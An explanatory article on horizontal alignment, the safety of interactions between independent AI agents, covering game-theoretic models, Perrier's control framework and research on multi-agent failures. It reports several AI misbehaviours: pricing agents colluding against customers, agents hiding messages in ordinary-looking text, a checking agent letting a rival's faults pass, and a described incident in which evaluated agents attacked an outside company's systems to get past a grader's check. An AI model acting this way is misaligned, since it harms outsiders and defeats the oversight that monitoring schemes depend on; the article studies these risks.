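# Horizontal alignment: safe and predictable interaction between independent AI systems

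## What horizontal alignment means and where it arises

Horizontal alignment is the problem of making separate AI systems interact safely with each other. These systems often come from different developers and work for different people, and their interactions can be unsafe even when each system works well on its own.

Suppose two people in the same town each have an AI assistant, and each tells it to keep every option open for dinner on Saturday. The first assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The second assistant starts a little later, tries every restaurant, and finds nothing. Both assistants followed their users' instructions exactly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this booking spree as a plausible near-term, though very low-stakes, example of what AI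 assistants could do to shared goods.

An assistant like this is an agent, an AI system that acts with some independence towards a goal someone gave it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes most current agents as language models running in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the dinner case, there are two principals, each with their own agent, and both agents are choosing from the same town's tables.

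### Perrier's definition

In June 2025, *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) defined the term explicitly. The paper argues that research on AI alignment should borrow from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system on course. It describes an AI system as a stack of ten layers, with physical hardware at the bottom, training and behaviour in the middle, and law and governance at the top. In this framework, horizontal alignment means securing "coherent, cooperative, or at least predictably safe interactions" between two or more stacks.

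Perrier does not explain how these three grades of success differ, but the dinner case suggests a reading. The assistants interact coherently if their actions fit together, so that one does not undo what the other has just done. They interact cooperatively if they reach an arrangement that serves both users, for instance by holding two tables each. Predictable safety requires much less. The assistants can go on competing for tables, provided that the users and the restaurants can foresee the limits of the competition and neither assistant breaks into the booking system to delete the other's reservations. The words "at least" make this the minimum. For some pairs of systems, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, the minimum is all that anyone can hope for, because good engineering cannot give them the same view of the right price.

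Systems that meet the middle grade can still harm people outside the arrangement. For example, two shops whose pricing agents cooperate smoothly will charge their customers more. Perrier lists harmful collusion against humans among the outcomes an analysis should look for. So cooperation between AI systems is worth having only if the people outside the arrangement can accept its effects.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including everyone the system affects. The difference lies in the harms and benefits to outsiders, which economists call externalities. Both dinner assistants are directly aligned, but the one that emptied the town's restaurants is not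 socially aligned.

Social alignment partly overlaps with horizontal alignment. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment but not of horizontal alignment, because it involves only one AI system. The colluding shops' agents, by contrast, cooperate well with each other but harm the customers. Because such failures come from a conflict between individual and group goals, and the code may be doing just what its owner intended, Korinek and Balwit look for remedies mostly in governance: norms, laws, markets, and the design of the technical environment.

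### What "vertical" means, and to whom

Horizontal alignment has a counterpart, vertical alignment, and writers use that term for different things.

Perrier uses "vertical alignment" to mean the internal coherence of a single stack. A choice at one layer affects the others. For example, badly designed training data can undermine a sophisticated safety filter further up.

Researchers in cooperative AI draw the distinction differently. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the field as a research programme on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It describes ordinary alignment work as dealing with "vertical" coordination problems, in which one clear principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. "Horizontal" problems have several principals, all of whose preferences should count. If the vertical problem is solved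 in this sense, a person and their agent have entirely common interests, and any remaining problems are between that pair and other pairs.

Perrier counts systems, while Dafoe and colleagues count principals. A company that sets ten of its own agents to work on one piece of software has a horizontal problem under Perrier's scheme but not under Dafoe and colleagues', because all ten agents answer to the same principal. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies this kind of case. It examines how far the good behaviour of one agent carries over to a group in which the agents share a goal, none has an adversarial role, and each runs on a model that its developer has already trained to behave well.

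The term has other uses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Anyone who wants control has to act through subsystems, which may be machines, people or departments. In this paper, vertical alignment is agreement between a subsystem's goals and the higher-level goals it is supposed to serve, and horizontal alignment is agreement between the goals of different subsystems. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, uses "vertical" for the relation between a composite agent and its parts, such as a company and its employees. The group considers almost all existing game theory horizontal, and says that a comparable theory of how a whole and its parts bargain with and reshape each other is missing. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, uses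 "horizontal alignment" to mean agreement among people, reached with algorithms that promote statements which opposed political camps both endorse.

Few researchers use the term "horizontal alignment." Most of the relevant work is called cooperative AI or multi-agent safety. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the second term. These terms differ somewhat in scope. Cooperative AI, as Dafoe and colleagues defined it, takes the agents' basic preferences as given and leaves the work of getting them right to others.

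The word "alignment" has two meanings in this literature. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) notes that researchers who build collaborating agents have begun to use it for agreement among the agents' own objectives, whereas in AI safety it has long meant agreement with human intentions and values. Agents can be aligned in the newer sense and still harm people, as the members of a cartel do.

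### Four ways in which AI systems meet

Perrier names three ways one system can affect another: contention for shared resources, influence on behaviour, and communication. Perrier also adds a fourth scenario, adversarial interaction between AIs from different developers. A single negotiation may involve all four.

Questions of horizontal alignment arise when independent agents need the same limited resource. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experimental set-up in which two agents each operate a continuous-integration service, which automatically tests programmers' changes, and both services depend on one shared test runner. One agent starts with all the capacity. Nobody tells either agent to share or compete, and sharing is not part of the first agent's task. Each unit of capacity would get eight times as much work done in the second agent's queue. The first agent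 could clear the second's entire backlog by giving it 12,000 units, which would otherwise complete one and a half batches of the first agent's own work.

One AI system can influence another's behaviour without sending it a message. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might each use a pricing program that reads the price on the other's sign. Each program is then part of the other's environment, because when one raises its price, the other responds, and that response becomes new data for the first.

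Agents that communicate pass information or requests to each other directly, as when several people's personal assistants try to arrange a group booking. *Worse Together* (2026) lists group bookings among the situations in which people increasingly delegate to separate agents that each hold only part of the information. The causes of failure it identifies include requests that never reach the other agent and requests that arrive but have no effect.

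Adversarial interaction can be as ordinary as haggling over a used car. The buyer's and seller's agents come from different companies, the seller's agent has the repair records, and each side gains only what the other loses on the price. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* covers a much higher-stakes case, bargaining failures between powerful systems from rival developers, and what those developers could agree beforehand to prevent a catastrophe.

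Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents with different principals by design. They consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups. Most of the meetings they did find were accidental, with productivity agents working for different people in one organisation encountering each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Consumers' agents had also started to use companies' customer services. These findings come from conversations at one point in time rather than from a survey.

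The same report sorts deployments by how much common authority the agents are under. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet in the open with no central authority. The dinner assistants meet in the open. Each restaurant can set its own booking terms, but nobody is in charge of both assistants.

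### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows why two faithful agents can produce a result that neither user likes. Suppose each dinner assistant can either wait until its user has decided and then book one table, or book everything now. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the first assistant's user and then for the second's.

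| | Second assistant waits | Second assistant books everything |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First assistant books everything | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents wait, both users can probably eat where they like. If only one agent books everything, its user can eat anywhere and the other user stays at home. If both rush, each books an arbitrary half of the town's restaurants, and each user is likely to find that the other's agent has booked the one they wanted.

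If the second assistant waits, the first assistant's user gets 4 if the first books everything and 3 if it waits. If the second books everything, the first user gets 1 if the first assistant does the same and 0 if it waits. Booking everything is better for the first user in both cases, and by symmetry the same holds for the second. So both assistants book everything, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had waited.

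The result is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Any game with this pattern of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Perrier also looks for Nash equilibria in a mathematical model of two interacting stacks, and uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example of an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

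Making the agents more loyal to their users would not help, because each would still have the same reason to rush. This is why theorists study delegation games, in which several principals each hand their choices to an agent. Changing the rules can help. Suppose restaurants charge anyone who books everything a fee worth 2 points. Against an opponent that waits, rushing scores 2 and waiting scores 3. Against an opponent that rushes, rushing scores −1 and waiting scores 0. Waiting is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to wait, even though neither agent's goals have changed.

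Most strategic situations contain some room for joint gain. Dafoe and colleagues place them on a range from games of pure common interest, where whatever benefits one player benefits the others, to games of pure conflict, with mixed-motive games in the broad middle. If two players have two options each and only the ranking of the results matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority involve at least some common interest. A third player almost always gives some pair a reason to team up. Counting possible games doesn't show how often each kind occurs in life, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare there too. They also found that machine-learning research had given pure conflict a lot of attention, most famously in chess, go and poker, partly because two-player games of this kind are unusually easy to solve.

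### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of interacting agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal. Two agents on one team share a goal in this sense, but two agents competing for the same prize do not. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with a driving simulation. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on rules for India that have drivers pull to the left. Both models aimed to clear the road, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the conflict, these results do not indicate how often real cars would collide. They do show that a model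 that is competent under its own rules can still fail alongside one trained on different rules. In game theory, everyone pulling right and everyone pulling left are both Nash equilibria, and miscoordination occurs here when the drivers follow different ones.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other, when the agents' goals differ but are not completely opposed. Wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes all count. The two assistants racing for tables are in conflict in this sense even if they never exchange a message.

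Collusion is cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where agents are meant to compete or act independently. It can be explicit or tacit. Tacit collusion happens without any agreement, for example when sellers match each other's visible prices. German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing programs spread widely from 2017, are a prominent suspected case. Intent is a poor test for collusion here because it is hard to say that a simple pricing program intends anything. Reid and colleagues similarly say that words like "negotiate" and "collude" describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like understanding.

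Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to decrease as agents become better at communicating and at modelling each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the incentives that cause them.

The same work lists seven risk factors, conditions that can bring on these failures largely regardless of what the agents' goals are:

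- Information asymmetries: one agent has knowledge that bears on a joint decision and another lacks it.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in the links between them, can alter the behaviour of a whole network.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, can favour traits such as deceptiveness.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can get into feedback loops that nobody predicted.
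- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would have benefited both sides.
- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: connections between agents give attackers new ways in.

The last of these can do damage whatever the agents' goals are. Some such failures come from incompetence or vulnerability and fit none of the three kinds.

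The table below gives examples of the three kinds of failure in the four scenarios. Other examples would fit most of the cells.

| Scenario | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource contention | Two agents on one team each leave the test runner free for the other, and it stands idle | Each agent takes all it can and the pool runs out | Bidding agents divide an auction's lots between them |
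| Behavioural influence | Two cars pull to opposite sides | Each agent takes more because the other did | Pricing programs follow each other's increases |
| Communication | News of a changed dinner time never arrives | The seller's agent misreports the state of the car | Agents hide messages in ordinary-looking text |
| Adversarial interaction | None, as the agents share no goal | Agents sabotage each other's work | An agent assigned to find faults in a rival's work lets them pass |

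The bottom right cell matters particularly for AI safety. Hammond and colleagues note that several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe have one system check or argue against another, and these proposals depend on the two systems not cooperating.

Guarding against one failure can also make another more likely. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrating agent, which assigns the tasks, contributed to agents deferring to one another when they were supposed to act independently. Training agents to resist manipulation makes them hold more firmly to their assigned goals, so they are less likely to join a group that has gone wrong but more likely to come into conflict with agents that have different goals.

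## A mathematical model of two AI systems that affect each other

Perrier defines horizontal alignment and also models it mathematically, using dynamic game theory, which studies players whose moves change a shared situation over time. The model describes each AI system by a set of numbers and specifies how quickly those numbers change, depending on what both systems do.

### Where two stacks touch

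The numbers can come from any layer of what Perrier calls the Alignment Control Stack. From the bottom up, its ten layers are:

1. Physical infrastructure: chips, networks and storage
2. System software, such as the operating system
3. AI frameworks, the software libraries that run models
4. Model architecture
5. The training process
6. Behavioural output: what the trained model produces
7. Interpretability and explanation
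8. Preference and reward: the goals and values that training aims for
9. Multi-agent and social interaction
10. Societal impact, including law

For each layer, Perrier lists what engineers can measure and what they can adjust. At layer 2, for example, they can measure how much memory a program uses and set a quota for it.

Two stacks can interact at several of these layers. They compete for resources at layers 1 and 2, influence each other's behaviour at layer 6, and communicate at layer 9, which also covers protocols and incentives. Knowing which layer a problem occurs at helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a memory quota can stop one agent from starving another of memory, but it can't stop an agent from sending a misleading message.

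### The equations

Call the two stacks A and B. Each has a state, $x_A$ or $x_B$, which is a list of numbers describing its condition, such as the length of its queue of jobs. Each also chooses an action, $u_A$ or $u_B$, such as how many jobs to start. Over a very short time $dt$, the states change as follows:

$$dx_A = f_A\,dt + \sigma_A\,dW_A$$

$$dx_B = f_B\,dt + \sigma_B\,dW_B$$

- $f_A$ is the predictable change in A's state per unit of time. It depends on the time, both states and both actions, so B can move A's state even while A does nothing.
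- $dW_A$ is a small random shock with an average of zero and a variance of $dt$.
- $\sigma_A$ sets how strongly the shock hits A. It also depends on both systems, so B can make A more erratic without pushing it in any particular direction.

The terms in B's equation have the same meanings with the roles exchanged.

Perrier assumes that the two sets of shocks are independent. This assumption fits poorly when both agents are built on the same language model, because they may make the same mistake at the same time. A modeller would have to add a shock common to both equations to include such correlated failures.

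Each system also has an objective, which Perrier treats as a cost to minimise:

$$J_A = \mathbb{E}\left[g_A + \int_0^T L_A\,dt\right]$$

$$J_B = \mathbb{E}\left[g_B + \int_0^T L_B\,dt\right]$$

Here $L_A$ is A's cost at each moment, which depends on both states and both actions, and the integral adds it up from the start until the final time $T$. $g_A$ is a further cost that depends on both systems' final states, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random shocks. The systems are in pure conflict if B's costs are A's with the sign reversed, and they share a goal if their costs are identical.

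### What an equilibrium has to satisfy

A strategy in this model is a rule, written $\pi_A^*$ or $\pi_B^*$ at equilibrium, that picks an action for every time and every pair of states. To find a Nash equilibrium, Perrier uses value functions. $V_A(t, x_A, x_B)$ is the cost A should expect to pay from time $t$ onwards if both systems follow their equilibrium strategies. The two value functions satisfy:

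$$-\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial t} = \min_{u_A}\left\{L_A + \mathcal{L}_A V_A\right\} \quad \text{with } u_B = \pi_B^*$$

$$-\frac{\partial V_B}{\partial t} = \min_{u_B}\left\{L_B + \mathcal{L}_B V_B\right\} \quad \text{with } u_A = \pi_A^*$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_A V_A$ is the expected rate at which A's future costs change as the states drift and shocks hit them. A's best action therefore minimises its current cost plus the change the action makes to its future costs. An action with a low current cost can be a bad choice if it leads to a state with high future costs.

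Each system's strategy appears in the other's equation, so the two equations must be solved together. The strategies also require each system to know both systems' states, but a company's agent cannot normally read the memory of a competitor's agent.

If the equilibrium is a bad one, Perrier offers four levers for changing the outcome:

- Change the objectives, by adding penalties or shared rewards until cooperation is the equilibrium.
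- Structure information, for example by giving the systems a channel for coordinating, or by closing a hidden one that they could use to collude.
- Restrict the actions that the systems may choose.
- Build strategies for one system that keep it acceptably safe across a range of bad behaviour by the other.

Only someone with authority over both can change both systems' objectives, information or permitted actions. A developer can build a robust strategy alone, so it is the most widely available option when agents interact in open environments.

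### Two schedulers on one machine

An invented example shows the levers at work. Two schedulers, programs that decide how much work to run, share a machine. The first chooses a load $u$ and the second a load $v$. The first earns

$$15u - \frac{u^2}{2} - \frac{uv}{4}$$

and the second earns the same with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. The terms are the value of the work, the rising cost of running more of it, and the slowdown from sharing the machine. There is no time or randomness here, and the schedulers maximise earnings instead of minimising costs.

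The first scheduler earns the most when the slope of its earnings, $15 - u - v/4$, is zero, so its best response is $u = 15 - v/4$. The second scheduler's best response is $v = 15 - u/4$. Both equations hold only when each load is 12, and each scheduler then earns 180 − 72 − 36 = 72.

If each scheduler ran a load of 10, each would earn 150 − 50 − 25 = 75. This is not an equilibrium, because either scheduler could raise its load to 12.5 and earn about 78, while the other's earnings would fall to about 69.

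A charge of 2.5 per unit of load fixes this by changing the schedulers' objectives. At a load of 10, each extra unit does 2.5 of harm to the other scheduler by slowing it down, so the charge makes each scheduler bear the harm it causes. The best response becomes $12.5 - v/4$, and the equilibrium moves to 10 each. The charge also takes 25 from each scheduler, which leaves each with 50, less than before. The machine's operator can solve this by giving each scheduler what the other paid. Neither can increase its refund by changing its own load, so the refund leaves the incentive unchanged and each ends up with 75.

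A cap of 10 on each load would also work, without any payments, but a cap adapts badly when conditions change. If the value of work rises from 15 to 18 per unit, the best load for the pair is 12 each, and each system earns 108. Under the old charge, they would choose 12.4 and each earn 107.9 before the charge and refund, while the old cap would keep them at 10, earning 105 each.

Information makes no difference if the schedulers meet only once, because each would still choose 12. If they meet repeatedly and can see each other's past loads, each can stay at 10 and threaten to go back to 12 for good if the other cheats. A scheduler that cheats gains about 3.1 once and loses 3 in every later round. The threat therefore deters cheating if the chance of another round is always a little better than even.

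For the robust strategy, suppose the first scheduler allows for the second malfunctioning and running a load as high as 20. A load of 10 gives the first scheduler the highest guaranteed earnings, 50, whereas 12 guarantees only 48. If both schedulers use this strategy, each chooses 10 and earns 75, more than at the Nash equilibrium. Too much caution lowers earnings, though. If each prepared for a load of 40, each would choose 5 and earn about 56.

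*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) found a similar "free lunch" in some simulations of vehicle convoys, inventory management and network control. In its method, each player prepares for an imaginary adversary that controls the other players and tries to do the most damage, but is penalized for departing from the strategies those players are expected to follow. A very large penalty gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A small penalty gives a result close to classical robust control, which treats the other players as arbitrary disturbances and is often too cautious.

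### When optimal responses make things worse

Even when a good equilibrium exists, the systems may not reach it. Suppose each scheduler repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's last load, and both start off equilibrium by the same amount in the same direction. With the slowdown coefficient at 0.25, as above, this error changes sign each round and shrinks to a quarter of its size. If the coefficient is 1.25, the best response is $15 - 1.25v$ and the equilibrium is 6.67 each. The error still changes sign each round, but it grows by a quarter. In the table, both schedulers start one unit above equilibrium.

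| Round | Each load, coefficient 0.25 | Each load, coefficient 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.00 | 7.67 |
| 1 | 11.75 | 5.42 |
| 2 | 12.06 | 8.23 |
| 3 | 11.98 | 4.71 |
| 4 | 12.00 | 9.11 |

In the ninth round of the unstable case, both schedulers stop work, since a load cannot be negative. Each then responds to the idle machine by choosing a load of 15, which results in a cost of about 169 for each. Both then stop again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each choice is optimal against the other scheduler's previous load, but the other scheduler has already changed that load. Calculating the equilibrium alone would not reveal this problem.

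Learning systems can also be stable or unstable. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, studied players that do not know other players exist. In their main application, each firm sees only the market price and its own output, and fits a model in which it is the only major firm. The model is wrong, but its estimates absorb the effects of the competitors' behaviour. Chu and colleagues proved that, under a stability condition, such learners reach the Nash equilibrium that fully informed players would reach. In simulations where the equilibrium was not globally stable, the learners could keep oscillating.

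Robust strategies can help here too, because they weaken each player's reaction. Velasevic and colleagues proved that repeated best responses converge in one class of games if the players' strategies are robust enough. In the unstable scheduler game, a suitable penalty on the imaginary adversary halves each response, to $7.5 - 0.625v$. Errors then shrink each round, and the loads settle at about 4.6. Each scheduler earns about 32 at these loads, compared with 22 at the Nash equilibrium.

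### Are AI systems too complex for the model?

Perrier's position paper does not solve the two-stack game or test it on real systems. To apply the equations, someone would have to know how each system behaves and what its objectives are, and be able to solve the resulting game. Perrier considers objections on all of these points.

One objection is that modern AI systems have billions of parameters and behaviour that is hard to model formally. Perrier replies that control theory was built to handle uncertainty, and that even approximate models can provide useful safety bounds. Work from 2026 gives this reply some support, but mostly in cases where engineers have greatly simplified the problem.

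Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, model an agent that can adjust its own settings, switch strategies, call tools and revise its goals. They derive conditions under which the agent stays stable, and show that changes that are safe separately can cause instability when combined. But they simplify the problem by modeling only one agent, treating messages from other agents as outside inputs, and setting the ambiguity of language to zero. Ambiguity is a large part of the problem when agents interact by writing to each other. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that there is still no general formal model of language-model agents rigorous enough for safety proofs.

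Approximate models can also mislead. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models the spread of false claims among agents with a growth factor like the one in the scheduler example, where errors amplify if the factor is above 1. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared this kind of measure with the errors that language models actually accumulated when they passed information along a chain, through a central hub or across a mesh. The measure ranked the networks in reverse order. It rated the chain the most stable, yet the chain accumulated about twice as much error as the others. The measure tracks how an existing error grows, but most of the error came from new random mistakes by each agent. In Perrier's notation, the measure captured $f$ when $\sigma$ mattered more. Perrier's equations include both terms, so this result counts against careless simplification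 more than against the framework.

The most encouraging test is in Anand and Pappas (2026), *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. They asked 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while hostile agents tried to stop them. Classical theory guarantees that some method of reaching agreement exists if fewer than a third of the agents are hostile. With two hostile agents, well within that limit, the honest agents agreed in only 1 of 10 trials at the standard setting. When Anand and Pappas added a classical filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees them, the honest agents agreed in all 10 trials. The filter did not require a model of how the agents think. However, the hostile agents' proposals were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker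 could evade the filter.

### Do language-model agents play the equilibrium?

Even a correct description of the payoffs may not predict what the agents do. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Gemini Pro agents a game much like the schedulers'. In the two-player version, the Nash equilibrium was a quantity of 5 each, and the best joint outcome was 3.75 each. Agents told to maximise only their current-round earnings went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents given a prompt that covered many rounds and encouraged cooperation moved from 5 to 3.75 by the fifth round without exchanging messages, then became selfish again as the last round approached. A prompt for the companion game told agents to signal with low bids and punish exploitation, so the experiment shows that agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but is weaker evidence of whether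 they would choose one unprompted.

They also found that, with more than two agents, play became erratic when each agent could see only the total of everyone's actions, even though its earnings depended on the others only through that total. Chu and colleagues had found the opposite for simpler learning algorithms, which converged much faster when total output was published. Designers therefore need to know what kind of agents they are dealing with before changing what those agents can see.

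Copies of one model can depart from the equilibrium even in a single round. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen models, telling each only that the other players were running the same model. Two consistently beat the Nash benchmark in two-player games, but performance fell sharply in teams of four or more.

Payments may also have more abrupt effects than the scheduler example suggests. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly choose among 16 positions. A bonus drew them towards one position and a competing reward towards another. A smooth model predicted that the average position would shift gradually as the payments changed. Instead, the agents clustered in all 72 runs, and the group jumped from one place to the other when the bonus overtook the reward. When the two payments were close,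 the group went to one place or the other by chance. The result undermines models that assume the agents stay scattered, but it is not evidence against equilibrium analysis in general, because a perfectly rational player would also jump in this game.

Modellers can try to infer unknown objectives from behaviour. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) does this for a linear version of Perrier's equations, but it takes the dynamics as known and assumes that the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. The experiments with language models show that assuming equilibrium can be risky.

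### Can anyone solve the game?

The tractability objection is partly about size. If ten numbers describe each system and a computer considers ten values of each number, a table of one value function would need $10^{20}$ entries for each moment.

In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis and colleagues (2022) studied games that move between states in discrete steps. They proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as a whole class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This is true with only two players who take turns, if the strategies may depend only on the current state and must be nearly optimal from every state.

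Perrier replies that practical controllers do not need perfect solutions. Model predictive control, for instance, plans a short way ahead, takes a step and plans again. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to approximate equilibria in games such as one where a person and a machine move an object together. Another option is to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be correlated and strategies can change over time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that algorithms can learn one such equilibrium in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game.

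This is a good reply when engineers understand the machines' physics. It is much weaker for two language-model agents, because a fast approximate solution is only as good as the equations it starts from, and nobody has equations for such agents.

### What if the goals are wrong?

Critics also point to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A formal method needs a precise objective, and a capable system may satisfy it in a way its designers did not want. Perrier answers that this problem affects every method based on optimisation, and that robust control can account for attempts to game the objective.

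The first part of the answer is true but does not solve the problem. The second part works only for the kinds of error the designer thought to include. In the scheduler example, a robust strategy protects the first scheduler if the second runs too much work, but it does not help if the operator charges for measured load and a scheduler finds a way to run work that the meter misses.

Some conclusions can be drawn without knowing the agents' goals in detail. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) models an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of agents under evaluation attacked an outside company's systems. In a mean field game, each agent responds to one aggregate instead of to many separate opponents. In Graber's model, agents attacked to find a way past a check they expected a grader to make on how they had obtained their answers. Graber proved that if the agents' confidence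 that there will be such a check stays below a threshold, the only equilibrium is for no agent to attack, whatever the values of the parameters that describe the agents.

The proof still depends on whether Graber correctly identified what the agents stood to gain. The model also cannot reproduce the discoveries that set off the attack. A handful of coordinating agents and their helpers made those discoveries, and a mean field game describes only the crowd that responded.

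## Why agents loyal to their own users can still fail together

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, route A, and a beachfront road, route B. Route A is worth 6 to each car and route B is worth 2. If both cars choose the same route, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on route A or 2 on route B.

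| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The first car does better on route A whatever the second car does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the second car takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the second takes B. The same is true for the second car, so both take A and get 3 each. If they took different routes, they would average 4.

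The dinner assistants in the prisoner's dilemma would both have gained by waiting. Here, splitting up leaves one car with 2, less than it gets in the traffic jam. The cars could agree to toss a coin for route A, and each would then get 4 on average. But the car that loses the toss can still get 3 by taking route A anyway, so it has a reason to break the agreement.

A delegation game has one table of payoffs for the agents and another for their principals. If the passengers' payoffs match the cars', each car has done the best it could for its passenger given the other car's choice, but the passengers are still stuck in traffic.

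In the full example, the first passenger prefers the beachfront, and the passengers get only 2 and 3 when both cars take the motorway. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, it would never do better by taking the motorway. It could take the beachfront and leave the motorway to the second car, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. So aligning a car with its passenger can solve this version of the problem, but not the version in which the cars were already aligned.

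### Measuring control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, between a principal and their agent, from problems of cooperation among the agents. They divide each into alignment, which concerns what the agents prefer, and capability, which concerns how well they achieve it. This gives four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Individual alignment (IA)** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 minus half the distance between their payoffs, after putting both on a common scale. Identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0. In the full example, the first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.
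- **Individual capability (IC)** is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent with a score of 0.9 gets at least 90% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best.
- **Collective alignment (CA)** is how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's overall welfare. Stronger preferences count for more. The cars score 1/3.
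- **Collective capability (CC)** is the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the agents are sure to achieve. If the cars are individually competent, they score 0 when they average 3 and 1 when they average 4.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control of every agent can still leave the principals almost as badly off as possible. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if payoffs run from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation might give each player 0.99 and mutual defection 0.01. Two competent agents, each perfectly aligned with its own principal, will both defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Moving the cooperation payoff closer to 1 and the defection payoff closer to 0 can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the full range of payoffs.

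Agents with nearly the same preferences can fail just as badly. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they do well or badly together. But if one player names 100, the other does better by naming 99 and getting 101. The same reasoning applies to 99 and each number below it, until both players name 2.

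### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare, $\hat{w}$, can fall below its highest possible value, $\hat{w}_\star$:

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i(1 - IA_i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R$$

The principals' loss is at most the sum of the losses from misaligned agents, from the agents' individual mistakes, and from their failure to cooperate, plus a remainder.

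- $n$ is the number of principals, $\hat{m}_i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how the distance between preferences is measured.
- $w_0$ is the agents' average welfare in their worst Nash equilibrium, $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest it can be once they make mistakes, and $w_\star$ is the highest it can be.
- $r^*$ converts the agents' units of welfare into the principals'.
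- $R$ covers cases where the agents weigh the parties' interests differently from the way the principals' welfare does.

If the cars are competent and share their passengers' payoffs, every term in the limit is zero except the cooperation term, $(1 - CC)(4 - 3)$. With no collective capability ($CC = 0$), the limit is 1, which is what the passengers lose in the traffic jam.

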